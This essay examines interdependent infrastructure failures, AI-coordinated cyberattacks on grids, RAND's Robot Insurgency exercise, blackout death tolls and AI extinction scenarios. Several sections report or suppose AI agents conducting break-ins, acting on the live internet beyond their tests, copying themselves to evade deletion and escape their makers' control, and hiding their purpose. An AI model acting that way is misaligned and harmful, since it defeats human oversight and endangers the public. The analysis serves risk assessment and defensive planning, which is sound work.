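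Phone problems also continued in some places after the power was back. The last electricity supplies returned after about 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), but DIGI's network remained crippled for more than a day, probably because central equipment in Lisbon had failed. Lusa's *Portugal* (2025), a news agency report on the Portuguese regulator's findings, says people had great difficulty reaching the emergency number from fixed lines, though calls worked wherever at least one mobile network did. Spain's markets regulator, CNMC (2026), has proposed improvements both to the grid and to other sectors that depend on it.

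### A model of two networks that fail together

The best-known theory of such failures comes from physics. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009 preprint; published in *Nature* in 2010) models a power network and a communication network with the same number of nodes. Each power station supplies one computer, which controls that station. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

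Suppose an accident destroys some power stations. Their computers fail, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. The power stations that relied on those computers then fail, and so on until the damage stops spreading or nothing is left.

If the links within each network are random, the result follows from one equation:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

Here p is the share of nodes that survive the initial accident, k is the average number of links per node, and S is the share still working at the end. The term e^(−kS) is the probability that a node has no link to the working cluster, so the bracket is the probability that it has at least one. The bracket is squared because the node and its partner each need such a link. For a single network, the equation is the same without the square.

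The square makes the system much more fragile. With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a working core until it has lost 75% of its nodes. Two coupled networks collapse suddenly after losing about 39%. An accident that destroys 35% of the nodes leaves 46% working, but one that destroys 39% leaves almost none, so an operator who watched only the number of working nodes would get little warning.

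Coupling also weakens networks that have a few very well-connected hubs. On its own, such a network usually survives random failures, because most failures hit unimportant nodes. In the coupled model, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in another network. That node fails easily, and the hub then fails too.

In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) model a cascade on a map of Italy's real power and communication networks, in which each server depends on the nearest power station. When one station fails, four servers lose power. Three more servers then lose their connection, the stations they control shut down, and eventually more than half of the system has failed. The researchers attribute Italy's 2003 blackout to this mutual dependence between the two networks.

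### Italy in 2003, and what the model leaves out

The official investigation found instead that the blackout began when a power line in Switzerland failed at 3:01 am after electricity jumped from it to a tree. The extra load on a second Swiss line probably made it sag, and it failed in the same way at 3:25. The remaining lines to Italy disconnected about 12 seconds later, and the Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after that. UCTE gives four main reasons for the blackout, and none is a failure of communications equipment.

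Communications failed mainly while crews were restoring power. At 6:31, three hours after the collapse, the national control room in Rome lost its data from the Florence area and northern Rome, and later from Naples and Palermo. The timing fits batteries running down, though that is a guess. UCTE found that the first losses did not slow the restoration much but that the later ones complicated it.

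Researchers seem to have added to the account of a two-way cascade as they cited one another. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (Parandehgheibi and Modiano, 2013) attributes the account to an earlier study by Rosato and colleagues. But according to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), that study's simulation made communications depend on power without making power depend on communications. The simulation did show that a small failure on the grid could disconnect the whole communication network.

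*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) disputes the physics as well as the history. Grid control networks almost always have backup batteries. A substation that loses contact with the control room keeps running, but nobody can adjust it remotely. Failures on a grid don't spread from neighbour to neighbour, because electricity reroutes along every available path and may overload a line hundreds of miles away.

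Researchers used a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes to test how connections to a communication network affect blackouts. In the most pessimistic version, generators and customers disconnected as soon as the local communication node failed, and adding connections between the two networks made large blackouts more likely. In a second version the communication nodes never lost power, and in a third they became more likely to fail as more of the local power supply went off. In both of these, more connections made the grid safer because operators could see trouble and reduce the load before it spread.

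Havlin and colleagues accept part of this. When they give enough of the nodes independent backup, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline.

Parandehgheibi and Modiano studied Italy's real power and communication networks and found that 13 nodes would have to fail simultaneously to bring down everything. Losing three routers, however, could black out a third of the grid, because they controlled so many substations in the north-west. The second result probably exaggerates the danger, because it is based on the assumption that a substation fails without a control signal. It can still help identify places where many substations rely on very few routers.

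The objection is convincing for the first minutes of a failure, when batteries are full, but it weakens with every hour as they drain, as happened with the Portuguese phone networks. The links between infrastructures are therefore unlikely to turn a small fault into a national collapse within seconds, but they can make a blackout that has already lasted half a day much harder to end.

### Can AI agents do the coordinating?

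An attacker who can't rely on failures to spread has to hit many systems separately, and until now people have had to prepare each attack. In Ukraine in 2015, hackers cut power at three distribution companies within about half an hour, after months of work inside the companies' networks. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that the limits on such attacks are human, including how quickly analysts can study targets, how many operations a team can run at once, and how soon it can replace tools that defenders have discovered.

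They also cite a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which attackers who gain more of one usually lose some of the others. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian energy and communications at the start of the 2022 invasion were limited in scale, and Ukraine recovered quickly. An American operation in Venezuela went better, since Caracas briefly lost power just as American forces arrived, but that was a single strike against a much weaker opponent.

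Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to remove these limits. They argue that if agents disable equipment faster than crews can restore it, the number of sites out of action keeps growing, and damage that crews could repair at any one site becomes permanent in practice. The argument also requires restored sites to remain open to attack, which crews can prevent by disconnecting them and running them by hand. Four of the five researchers work for Cisco or Dreadnode, which have a commercial interest in AI security.

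Events in 2025 and 2026 support part of this forecast by showing that AI can run many break-in attempts in parallel. A Chinese group used an AI agent against about thirty organisations with little human labour, and some 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. But the Hugging Face agents attacked one company for a few days, and neither operation is known to have touched industrial equipment. There is no public case of AI agents keeping hidden access to dozens of different plants and then attacking them all at once.

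In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese government hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure companies' IT networks for at least five years. Hackers can therefore stay hidden for a long time, at least in office networks. No one has yet shown that they can move into the control systems of many different plants and successfully attack them all at once.

Secrecy also gets harder as the number of simultaneous break-ins grows. Suppose an attacker needs hidden access to 50 plants, and each intrusion has a 95% chance of going unnoticed until the day of the attack. If detections are independent, the chance that all 50 stay hidden is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Each intrusion would need a 98.6% chance of staying hidden to raise that to 50%. One discovery might not ruin the plan, because the victim may not warn others or may not understand what it has found. But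 if the agents share tools or methods, the other 49 plants can learn what to look for from one plant's warning. An attacker could give every agent different tools, and AI makes that kind of work easier.

GovAI also identified coordination as the main obstacle to a very large attack on the American grid. AI has removed much of the labour from the early stages of such an attack, but there is little evidence yet that it has done the same for the later stages.

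### The argument about military AI cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar argue most directly that machines could do all of it. Their "military AI cyber agent" is a weapon that plans and carries out cyberattacks without human involvement. They divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from studying the target to the final act, and find existing AI tools for the first six. Their case is weakest for the last stage, and they acknowledge that no public evidence shows anyone has deployed a complete weapon. The technical part of their argument is stronger now than when they wrote it in June 2025, because models have since taken over whole simulated networks from start to finish.

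The paper also explains why governments would build such a weapon. Threatening to cut off electricity, fuel and water is a useful way to pressure an enemy. A weapon that retaliates automatically could also deter an attack that might destroy the government or cut its communications. That would appeal to small countries without nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind could lead governments to deploy these weapons before testing them properly.

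The most important step in the argument is that software could keep running by copying itself. It could spread copies around the world, or divide itself among many computers and replace the parts that defenders delete, so defenders could never be sure they had found all of it. A tank or drone that escapes control, by contrast, soon runs out of fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar conclude that a weapon built to attack infrastructure could keep doing so after its makers had lost control of it.

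They answer the objection that AI agents are too fragile by pointing out that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because messages follow published rules. That is true of moving between computers but not of operating a plant, where a command can follow the rules without revealing what the valve it controls does. The only attack they work through in detail erases an electoral commission's records, which requires no knowledge of machinery.

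Sceptics also say that a large AI model could not copy itself unnoticed. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being detected in time. But running the model is harder to hide than copying it, because it uses expensive chips that somebody is paying for. Dubber and Lazar admit that spreading the model over many ordinary computers would make it slow, but they expect engineers to reduce the problem within a few years. A slow model could still wait inside a network for months, but it would struggle to outpace repair crews at a hundred sites.

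### What former officials expect

The seven former officials and security experts whom Axios interviewed in February 2026 were mostly worried, but about different things. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, fears that AI will help enemies cut the power and disable the backup systems. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, is certain that an attack of unprecedented size will come, but can't say whether it is one year away or five. Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency, suggests that a government that has already hacked into food or water systems might lose control of its AI agent and accidentally cause an outage. The group tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

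Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects the big attack to hit a few targets or one industry. He thinks it makes no sense for an attacker to use up its best tools on everything at once. This is a good argument as long as those tools are scarce. If AI can produce new ones easily, an attacker has less reason to save them.

In the interviews, the experts give informed opinions about motive and vulnerability but no new technical evidence. None of them explains how an attacker would make many different plants fail on the same day.

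### Variety, detection and defenders' AI

The variety of industrial equipment is still the strongest obstacle to hitting many systems at once. An attacker with more agents can study more sites, but reusing a successful attack at another plant works well only when the two plants are alike.

Early detection depends on who is monitoring the system. AISI employs specialists in this problem, yet it took three days to notice that agents in its own tests were acting on the live internet. That is slow for stopping a theft, but still shorter than the weeks or months an intruder would need to learn how a plant works. Industrial networks also tend to be more predictable than office networks because the same devices exchange the same kinds of message every day, so unusual commands should stand out.

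AI can help to spot attacks. Dubber and Lazar recommend software that learns a plant's normal behaviour, along with decoy systems that lure in an attacking agent so that defenders can study it. They also want operators to divide their networks into separate zones. A large grid company can afford all this, but a small waterworks may have nobody on duty at night to read the alarm.

### Shared suppliers

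An attacker can reach many targets through a product or service they share, without coordinating separate break-ins. Most of the widest failures of the past decade began with something shared, whether or not anyone intended harm.

| Event | What failed together | Why it failed together |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015: attack | Three electricity distributors supplying over 200,000 people | Hackers prepared each company separately |
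| Europe, 2022: attack | Tens of thousands of satellite modems | One operator, Viasat, served them all |
| France, October 2026: attack | Refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets | The shops used similar controllers |
| Worldwide, 2024: accident | About 8.5 million computers | CrowdStrike sent them one faulty update |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025: accident | Electricity for about 60 million people | One grid connected them |

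Accidents have caused wider outages than deliberate attacks. The CrowdStrike update reached organisations around the world in 78 minutes, and one contractor's work on a shared network stopped departures across the United States. The Iberian accident cut off power to roughly 300 times as many people as the separately prepared attack in Ukraine, which took months of work.

The other two attacks in the table exploited systems that many organizations shared. Russia's attack on Viasat's satellite network on the morning of the 2022 invasion was aimed at Ukraine, but it also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The turbines kept generating power because their controllers didn't need the satellite link. NotPetya began with accounting software that many Ukrainian companies used.

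For an attacker with AI, one supplier is a more promising target than a hundred plants, though the harm would reach only that supplier's customers. A city's power, water and phone companies seldom use the same industrial controllers, but they may well use the same security software, login service or cloud provider. Losing one of these would disrupt the companies' offices first, and their machinery only where it depends on office systems. City authorities could find many of these overlaps in advance by asking each company which outside services it can't operate without and comparing the answers.

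## Shutting down, repairing, and how many would die

An attack on many systems becomes a lasting catastrophe only if people can neither stop the hostile machines nor restore essential services. Participants in an American crisis exercise doubted that their government could shut down the right machines in time. Real outages are more reassuring. In Puerto Rico, a hurricane and months without power killed about one person in a thousand, though the mainland United States was still functioning and could send help.

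### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They faced the same crisis in two turns, without having prepared.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they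 want.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed an AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek close cooperation with it in the same week, so if the players guessed wrong in the first turn, the country could lose its most important partner in the second.

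Players in every run therefore wanted faster ways to trace an attack, which may be hard to achieve. Weeks after the American ground stop of November 2026, the companies and officials involved were still disputing its cause, even though there had been no attack. The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and cars.

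The exercise shows how officials and analysts reason in such a crisis, not how likely the crisis is. RAND wrote the deaths and the spread of the agents into the scenario, so the game didn't test whether agents could cause those deaths or spread that way. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run was the only one in which every player was an official. Smith and colleagues reasonably use the game to find gaps in preparation.

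### Choosing what to switch off

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they thought the government had little ability to do it. They did not know which machines were in use across the country, which were most vulnerable, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. To decide which infrastructure to disconnect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which doesn't identify, for example, the pumping stations most at risk.

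The government would also need others to cooperate. According to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, private companies own most American infrastructure and usually don't have to cooperate. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would coordinate the response but has no clear power to direct other parts of the government. Many robots come from abroad, so American officials would need help from foreign makers too.

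The quickest way to stop a whole fleet is through its maker's servers, but an attacker may already control those. Some players therefore suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. These can work even when the software is compromised, but somebody has to reach each machine. A remote switch can stop thousands at once, but an intruder who gained control of it could also do this. Players in two runs were concerned about the effects on security and civil rights of putting shutdown switches in so many products.

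Switching off a delivery robot does little harm, but switching off a waterworks would cut off the water, just as the attacker intended. It is more useful to disconnect the plant from outside networks and keep it running by hand. In the second turn, players in every run expected that the agents had compromised much of the country's infrastructure, perhaps beyond easy recovery. They wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care. Players in one run added that they would also need a separate, trusted way to communicate.

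The players also considered attacking the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse (EMP) weapons, which damage electronics with a burst of energy. A large enough pulse could cause the blackout they were trying to prevent.

In real incidents, AI agents have been easier to stop. AISI could end its agents' runs quickly because they depended on computers that the institute controlled. RAND's second turn assumes that the agents already run on machines all over the world, which removes that advantage. This assumption makes the game much harder to win and has the least evidence of any assumption in the game.

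### Restarting and repairing a grid

A power station needs electricity to start, because its pumps, fans and controls run on it. To restart a grid after a complete collapse, which engineers call a black start, operators begin with the few stations that can start on their own, such as hydroelectric plants and gas turbines with diesel starting engines. These stations supply the power to start larger ones. Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, because adding too many at once would pull down the frequency and trip the generators again. They build up several separate areas this way and join them when their generators are in step.

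A neighbouring grid with power makes a restart much quicker, as Italy's recovery in 2003 showed. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, report that parts of northern Spain and Andalusia had electricity again about four and a half hours after the collapse, while other areas waited longer. Those regions are the closest to the lines from France and Morocco. If a restart is slow, the batteries that substations use to operate their switches can run out, often in less than a day. Crews then have to bring generators to one substation after another.

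Workers can keep the power on by hand long after an attack has ruined the control system. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, customers got their electricity back within hours, but workers were still operating some circuit breakers manually more than two months later.

Broken transformers would delay recovery far more than broken computers. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build them to order. In 2024, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, put the wait for a large transformer at 80 to 210 weeks. In TheBlaze (2016), former congressman Roscoe Bartlett cited an estimate that an electromagnetic pulse could destroy 100 to 200 large transformers and leave the grid down for a year or more.

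But power can return before new transformers arrive, because utilities keep some spares, move transformers from less important sites, and route power around damaged substations. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, though repairs took 27 days. Losing 100 large transformers would be much worse, but operators could still use the surviving lines to supply hospitals and waterworks and rotate power among other customers.

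Repairs are slower if the attacker keeps interfering. Suppose crews need R days on average to restore a site, and the attacker needs A days on average to disable it again. The share of sites out of action then settles at

R / (R + A)

If crews need one day to restore a site and the attacker needs nine to disable it again, 10% of sites are out at any time. If both need three days, half are out. Faster repair lowers the share, but crews can lower it more by disconnecting restored sites from the network. A remote attacker would then need so long to disable a site again that the share would fall towards zero, unless the attacker sent people to the sites or crews reconnected them too early.

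### How many people died in past outages

Officials often count only deaths that a doctor or coroner has linked to a disaster. If a man's heart fails as he climbs the stairs because the lift has stopped, and nobody records the connection, his death is left out. Researchers therefore also estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would expect for that time of year. This estimate includes indirect deaths, but it is a range, not an exact number, and it can't show which deaths the disaster caused.

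Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, found about 90 excess deaths in New York during the blackout of 14–15 August 2003. They estimated expected deaths from the city's records for 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather and for seasonal and long-term trends. Fatal accidents rose by 122% and other deaths by 25%. Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of the month, rather than dipping as they would have if the blackout had killed only people who were about to die anyway. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists possible reasons for the deaths, including slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and the effort of managing without lifts and subways.

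The Texas outages of February 2021 came during a severe freeze. The Texas Department of State Health Services (2021) confirmed 246 deaths from the storm, counting only those that a medical certifier had verified. According to Insurance Journal (2022), cold killed 161 people, 25 died when an existing illness got worse, for example because they could not get dialysis or oxygen, and 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

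BuzzFeed News (2021) compared deaths in Texas from all causes except COVID-19 with the pattern of 2015 to 2019. Its best estimate was 702 excess deaths in a single week, with a range of 426 to 978. KUT (2021) reports no spike in deaths in neighbouring states that were hit hard by the same storm but did not have such widespread outages. The loss of power therefore probably caused much of the increase, although the cold made the outages far more dangerous.

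The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal happened in mild weather, and officials confirmed eight deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a range of 28 to 300, and found no clear increase in Portugal. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of the Spanish total. Over the whole week, the excess was no longer clear, perhaps because some very frail people had died only a few days early. Spain's own monitoring system gave a similar estimate of 147, but with a range that includes zero (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*).

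The best evidence on a long outage comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed the grid in September 2017. Residents went without power for 84 days on average, according to *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*. *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* reports that only nine of 68 hospitals had power again after a month.

The first official death toll from Hurricane Maria was 64. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, trace how it rose. A study for the Puerto Rican government raised it to 2,975, and a later review that adjusted for people leaving the island suggested 3,000 to 3,500. Cowan and colleagues counted 1,650 more deaths than in the same months a year earlier, a simpler comparison that doesn't adjust for the shrinking population. Another team surveyed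 households and estimated 4,645 deaths, but its range was about 800 to 8,500.

All of these figures include deaths from wind, floods and damaged roads as well as from the blackout. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* separates these effects better by comparing Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with homes that kept it. It reports that deaths in the following week were about 25% higher in the homes without power.

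### A week without power for 100 million people

These death tolls give a first estimate for GovAI's scenario, in which 100 million people lose power for a week. New York had about 90 excess deaths among 8 million people in roughly a day. At the same rate, the larger blackout would kill

90 × (100 / 8) × 7 ≈ 7,900 people

The same calculation for the other outages requires an estimate of how long people went without power. For Texas, it assumes that 19 million people lost power for an average of 42 hours, based on a University of Houston survey. It assumes 45 million people and 10 hours for Spain, and 3.3 million people and 84 days for Puerto Rico.

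| Outage | Excess deaths | Million person-days without power | Deaths per million person-days | Deaths at that rate among 100 million people in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2003 | About 90 | 8 | 11 | 7,900 |
| Texas, 2021 | 702 | 33 | 21 | 15,000 |
| Spain, 2025 | 167 | 19 | 9 | 6,200 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 2,975 | 277 | 11 | 7,500 |

The four results are surprisingly close, given how much the outages differed in length and weather. Some of the agreement is probably luck, since the ranges around the Texan and Spanish death tolls are wide. About 18,000 of every 100 million Americans die in an ordinary week, so 8,000 extra deaths would be a national disaster but far from doomsday.

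The true figure could be far higher, because the calculation assumes that the seventh day without power is no deadlier than the first. In a short outage, hospitals have fuel for their generators, water towers are partly full, and patients have medicine at home. In a longer one, these reserves run out at about the same time over a large area, and suppliers may have no power to pump fuel or take orders.

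Deaths among kidney patients could quickly raise the total. About half a million Americans need dialysis, usually three times a week, and most would die within a week or two without it. A population of 100 million would include about 150,000 of them. If one in ten could not get treatment in time, 15,000 would die, nearly twice the estimate based on New York. Dialysis also needs a lot of clean water, so a clinic with a generator may still have to close.

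The rate in Puerto Rico stayed low over a much longer period, but the mainland sent fuel, generators and medical supplies, and some patients went there for treatment. In GovAI's scenario, more than 200 million Americans would still have power and could help, but they would have to supply 30 times as many people as live in Puerto Rico, so each person would probably get less. A week-long blackout of that size could plausibly kill tens of thousands of people, particularly in very hot or cold weather.

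### The argument against "cyber-doom"

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, argued in *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011) that scenarios of collapse after a cyberattack ignore history. Before the Second World War, many military planners expected that bombing cities would cause mass panic and bring down governments. People in bombed cities suffered terribly, but most kept working. Researchers who study natural disasters and blackouts have also found that panic is rare and that neighbours usually help one another. Lawson concludes that modern societies are more resilient than planners tend to assume.

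Lawson's evidence is strongest against scenarios in which disorder causes most of the deaths, as in *Leave the World Behind*. It also bears on a disagreement among players in the Robot Insurgency exercise. Some wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. If he is right, officials can worry less about panic and have more reason to give people accurate instructions.

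The main reply to Lawson is that past disasters left outside help intact. London could draw on the rest of Britain and on American supplies during the Blitz, and New York's blackout ended before most households ran out of food. A failure that covered a whole continent for months would have no close precedent. Cooperation also can't replace supplies that neighbours can't make themselves, such as insulin. Lawson's history is therefore a good guide to how people would behave, but a poor guide to how many would survive once stocks ran out.

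### Would a year without power kill 90% of Americans?

The claim that most people would die comes from arguments about electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attacks, not hacking. A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground can send a damaging pulse over a very wide area. In AllSides' *Author* (2025), the novelist William Forstchen says that 90% of Americans would die within a year of such an attack, an estimate he attributes to a commission that Congress set up to study the threat.

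Forstchen's own novel seems to have played a large part in the figure's history. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes a House hearing of 10 July 2008 on the commission's work. Bartlett described an advance copy of the novel, *One Second After*, in which 90% of the population is dead after a year. The commission's chairman, William Graham, replied that this was in the correct range. He reasoned that a basically rural economy might support about 30 million Americans, a tenth of the population at the time.

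In HSToday, Forstchen writes that the commission's published findings first made him aware of the danger, so the commission's work helped inspire his novel. The commission's chairman endorsed the novel's death toll, and people now cite the commission as its source.

The commission's defenders deny that its warning came from a novel, a claim The National Interest calls a "preposterous falsehood". They are right that the commission's experts expected enormous losses regardless of the novel. One of them, Lowell Wood, told Congress that a blackout of more than a year would kill tens of millions of people, "perhaps a great deal more". Power Magazine reports that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee about two estimates, one of which was that two thirds of the population would die. Because the estimates range from tens of millions to 270 million deaths, they look more like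 informed guesses than calculations.

The argument for 90% is mainly about food. In CBN News' *Novelist, Expert Says Potential Nuclear EMP Attack Isn't Just Fiction*, Peter Pry, who worked for the commission, says the country has only a 30-day reserve of food and could not pump enough water to grow more. The 30-day figure may be roughly right for shops and warehouses, but it leaves out grain. An American maize harvest is about 380 million tonnes. At 3,600 kilocalories per kilogram, that would give 340 million people 2,000 kilocalories a day for more than five years. Most of the maize normally feeds animals or becomes fuel, and much of it sits in silos far from the big cities. Being unable to transport, mill and distribute food is therefore a greater danger than running out of it.

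Whether people starved would depend largely on diesel. An EMP might disable many vehicles at once, but a hacked grid would leave most lorries, tractors and portable generators working. The government could reserve fuel for food and water, and crews could restore power to refineries early. Graham's comparison with a rural economy also seems too pessimistic. About 50 million people lived in the United States in 1880, when the country had no electricity grid and exported grain. But they had working horses, hand tools and skills that few Americans have today.

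Past disasters offer little support for a 90% death toll. Reaching it in a year would require about 2,500 deaths per million people per day, more than 200 times the rate in New York or Puerto Rico. In the 1990s, North Korea lost much of its fuel and electricity and then suffered a famine that killed perhaps 3 to 5% of its people, though other countries sent food. A year without power across the United States could well kill millions, and tens of millions if food distribution failed. But no published calculation justifies the certainty of the 90% figure, which also depends on crews restoring almost nothing in 12 months.

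### From catastrophe to extinction

Even if 90% of Americans died, the dead would be less than 4% of humanity. A permanent worldwide blackout would kill far more people, but roughly 700 million already live without electricity. Many of them would suffer from losing imported food, fuel and medicine, while others grow much of their own food and don't depend on a distant grid for water. Humanity would go extinct only if something else killed the survivors.

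In Government Executive's *Newt Gingrich's Plan to Stave Off the Apocalypse* (2014), Pry describes more than 100 American nuclear reactors melting down as at Fukushima in Japan. Reactors shut down automatically when they lose the grid, but their fuel still needs cooling, and American plants typically keep about a week of diesel for their emergency generators. If nobody delivers more, many reactors could melt down. The meltdowns would contaminate large areas and could cause many cancers, but the fallout would not kill everyone on Earth.

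RAND researchers looked for a more complete route to human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study and also worked on Robot Insurgency, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

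The researchers did not find that nuclear war would cause extinction. They expect that some people would survive the explosions, fallout and global cooling even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. An engineered pandemic was more threatening, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could neither establish that an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

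The climate route came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Certain industrial gases trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet too hot for people. The researchers considered this a true extinction threat, but they were unsure what an AI would contribute to it. Somebody would have to produce the chemicals on an enormous scale for years without others noticing or stopping it.

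According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes: extinction as its objective, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep operating without people. A blackout would make it harder to operate without people, and the robots in use in 2026 can't replace human maintenance workers.

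Critics object that the study covers only methods its authors could think of, while a far more capable AI might find others. They also argue that an AI would not have to kill everyone quickly. Conquerors rarely kill a whole population to make it surrender, and an AI that had gained lasting control could take as long as it liked to kill the survivors. These are fair objections to any claim that extinction is impossible, but they don't make blackouts or hijacked cars more likely to cause it, because that would depend on how the AI gained lasting control and what it did afterwards.

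The wider debate about extinction also focuses on weapons and loss of control. When Anthropic researchers publicly warned in September 2026 that AI could kill off humanity, Axios summarised the main fears as people using very powerful AI as a weapon or losing control of it, with biological and chemical weapons among the possible means.

An infrastructure failure could still make extinction by other means more likely. The RAND researchers point out that a much smaller population in a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. A country that had been without power for months would struggle to detect a new disease, make a vaccine or deliver it. If an attack combined a blackout with a disease, the blackout would weaken the response, but the disease would have to cause most of the deaths.
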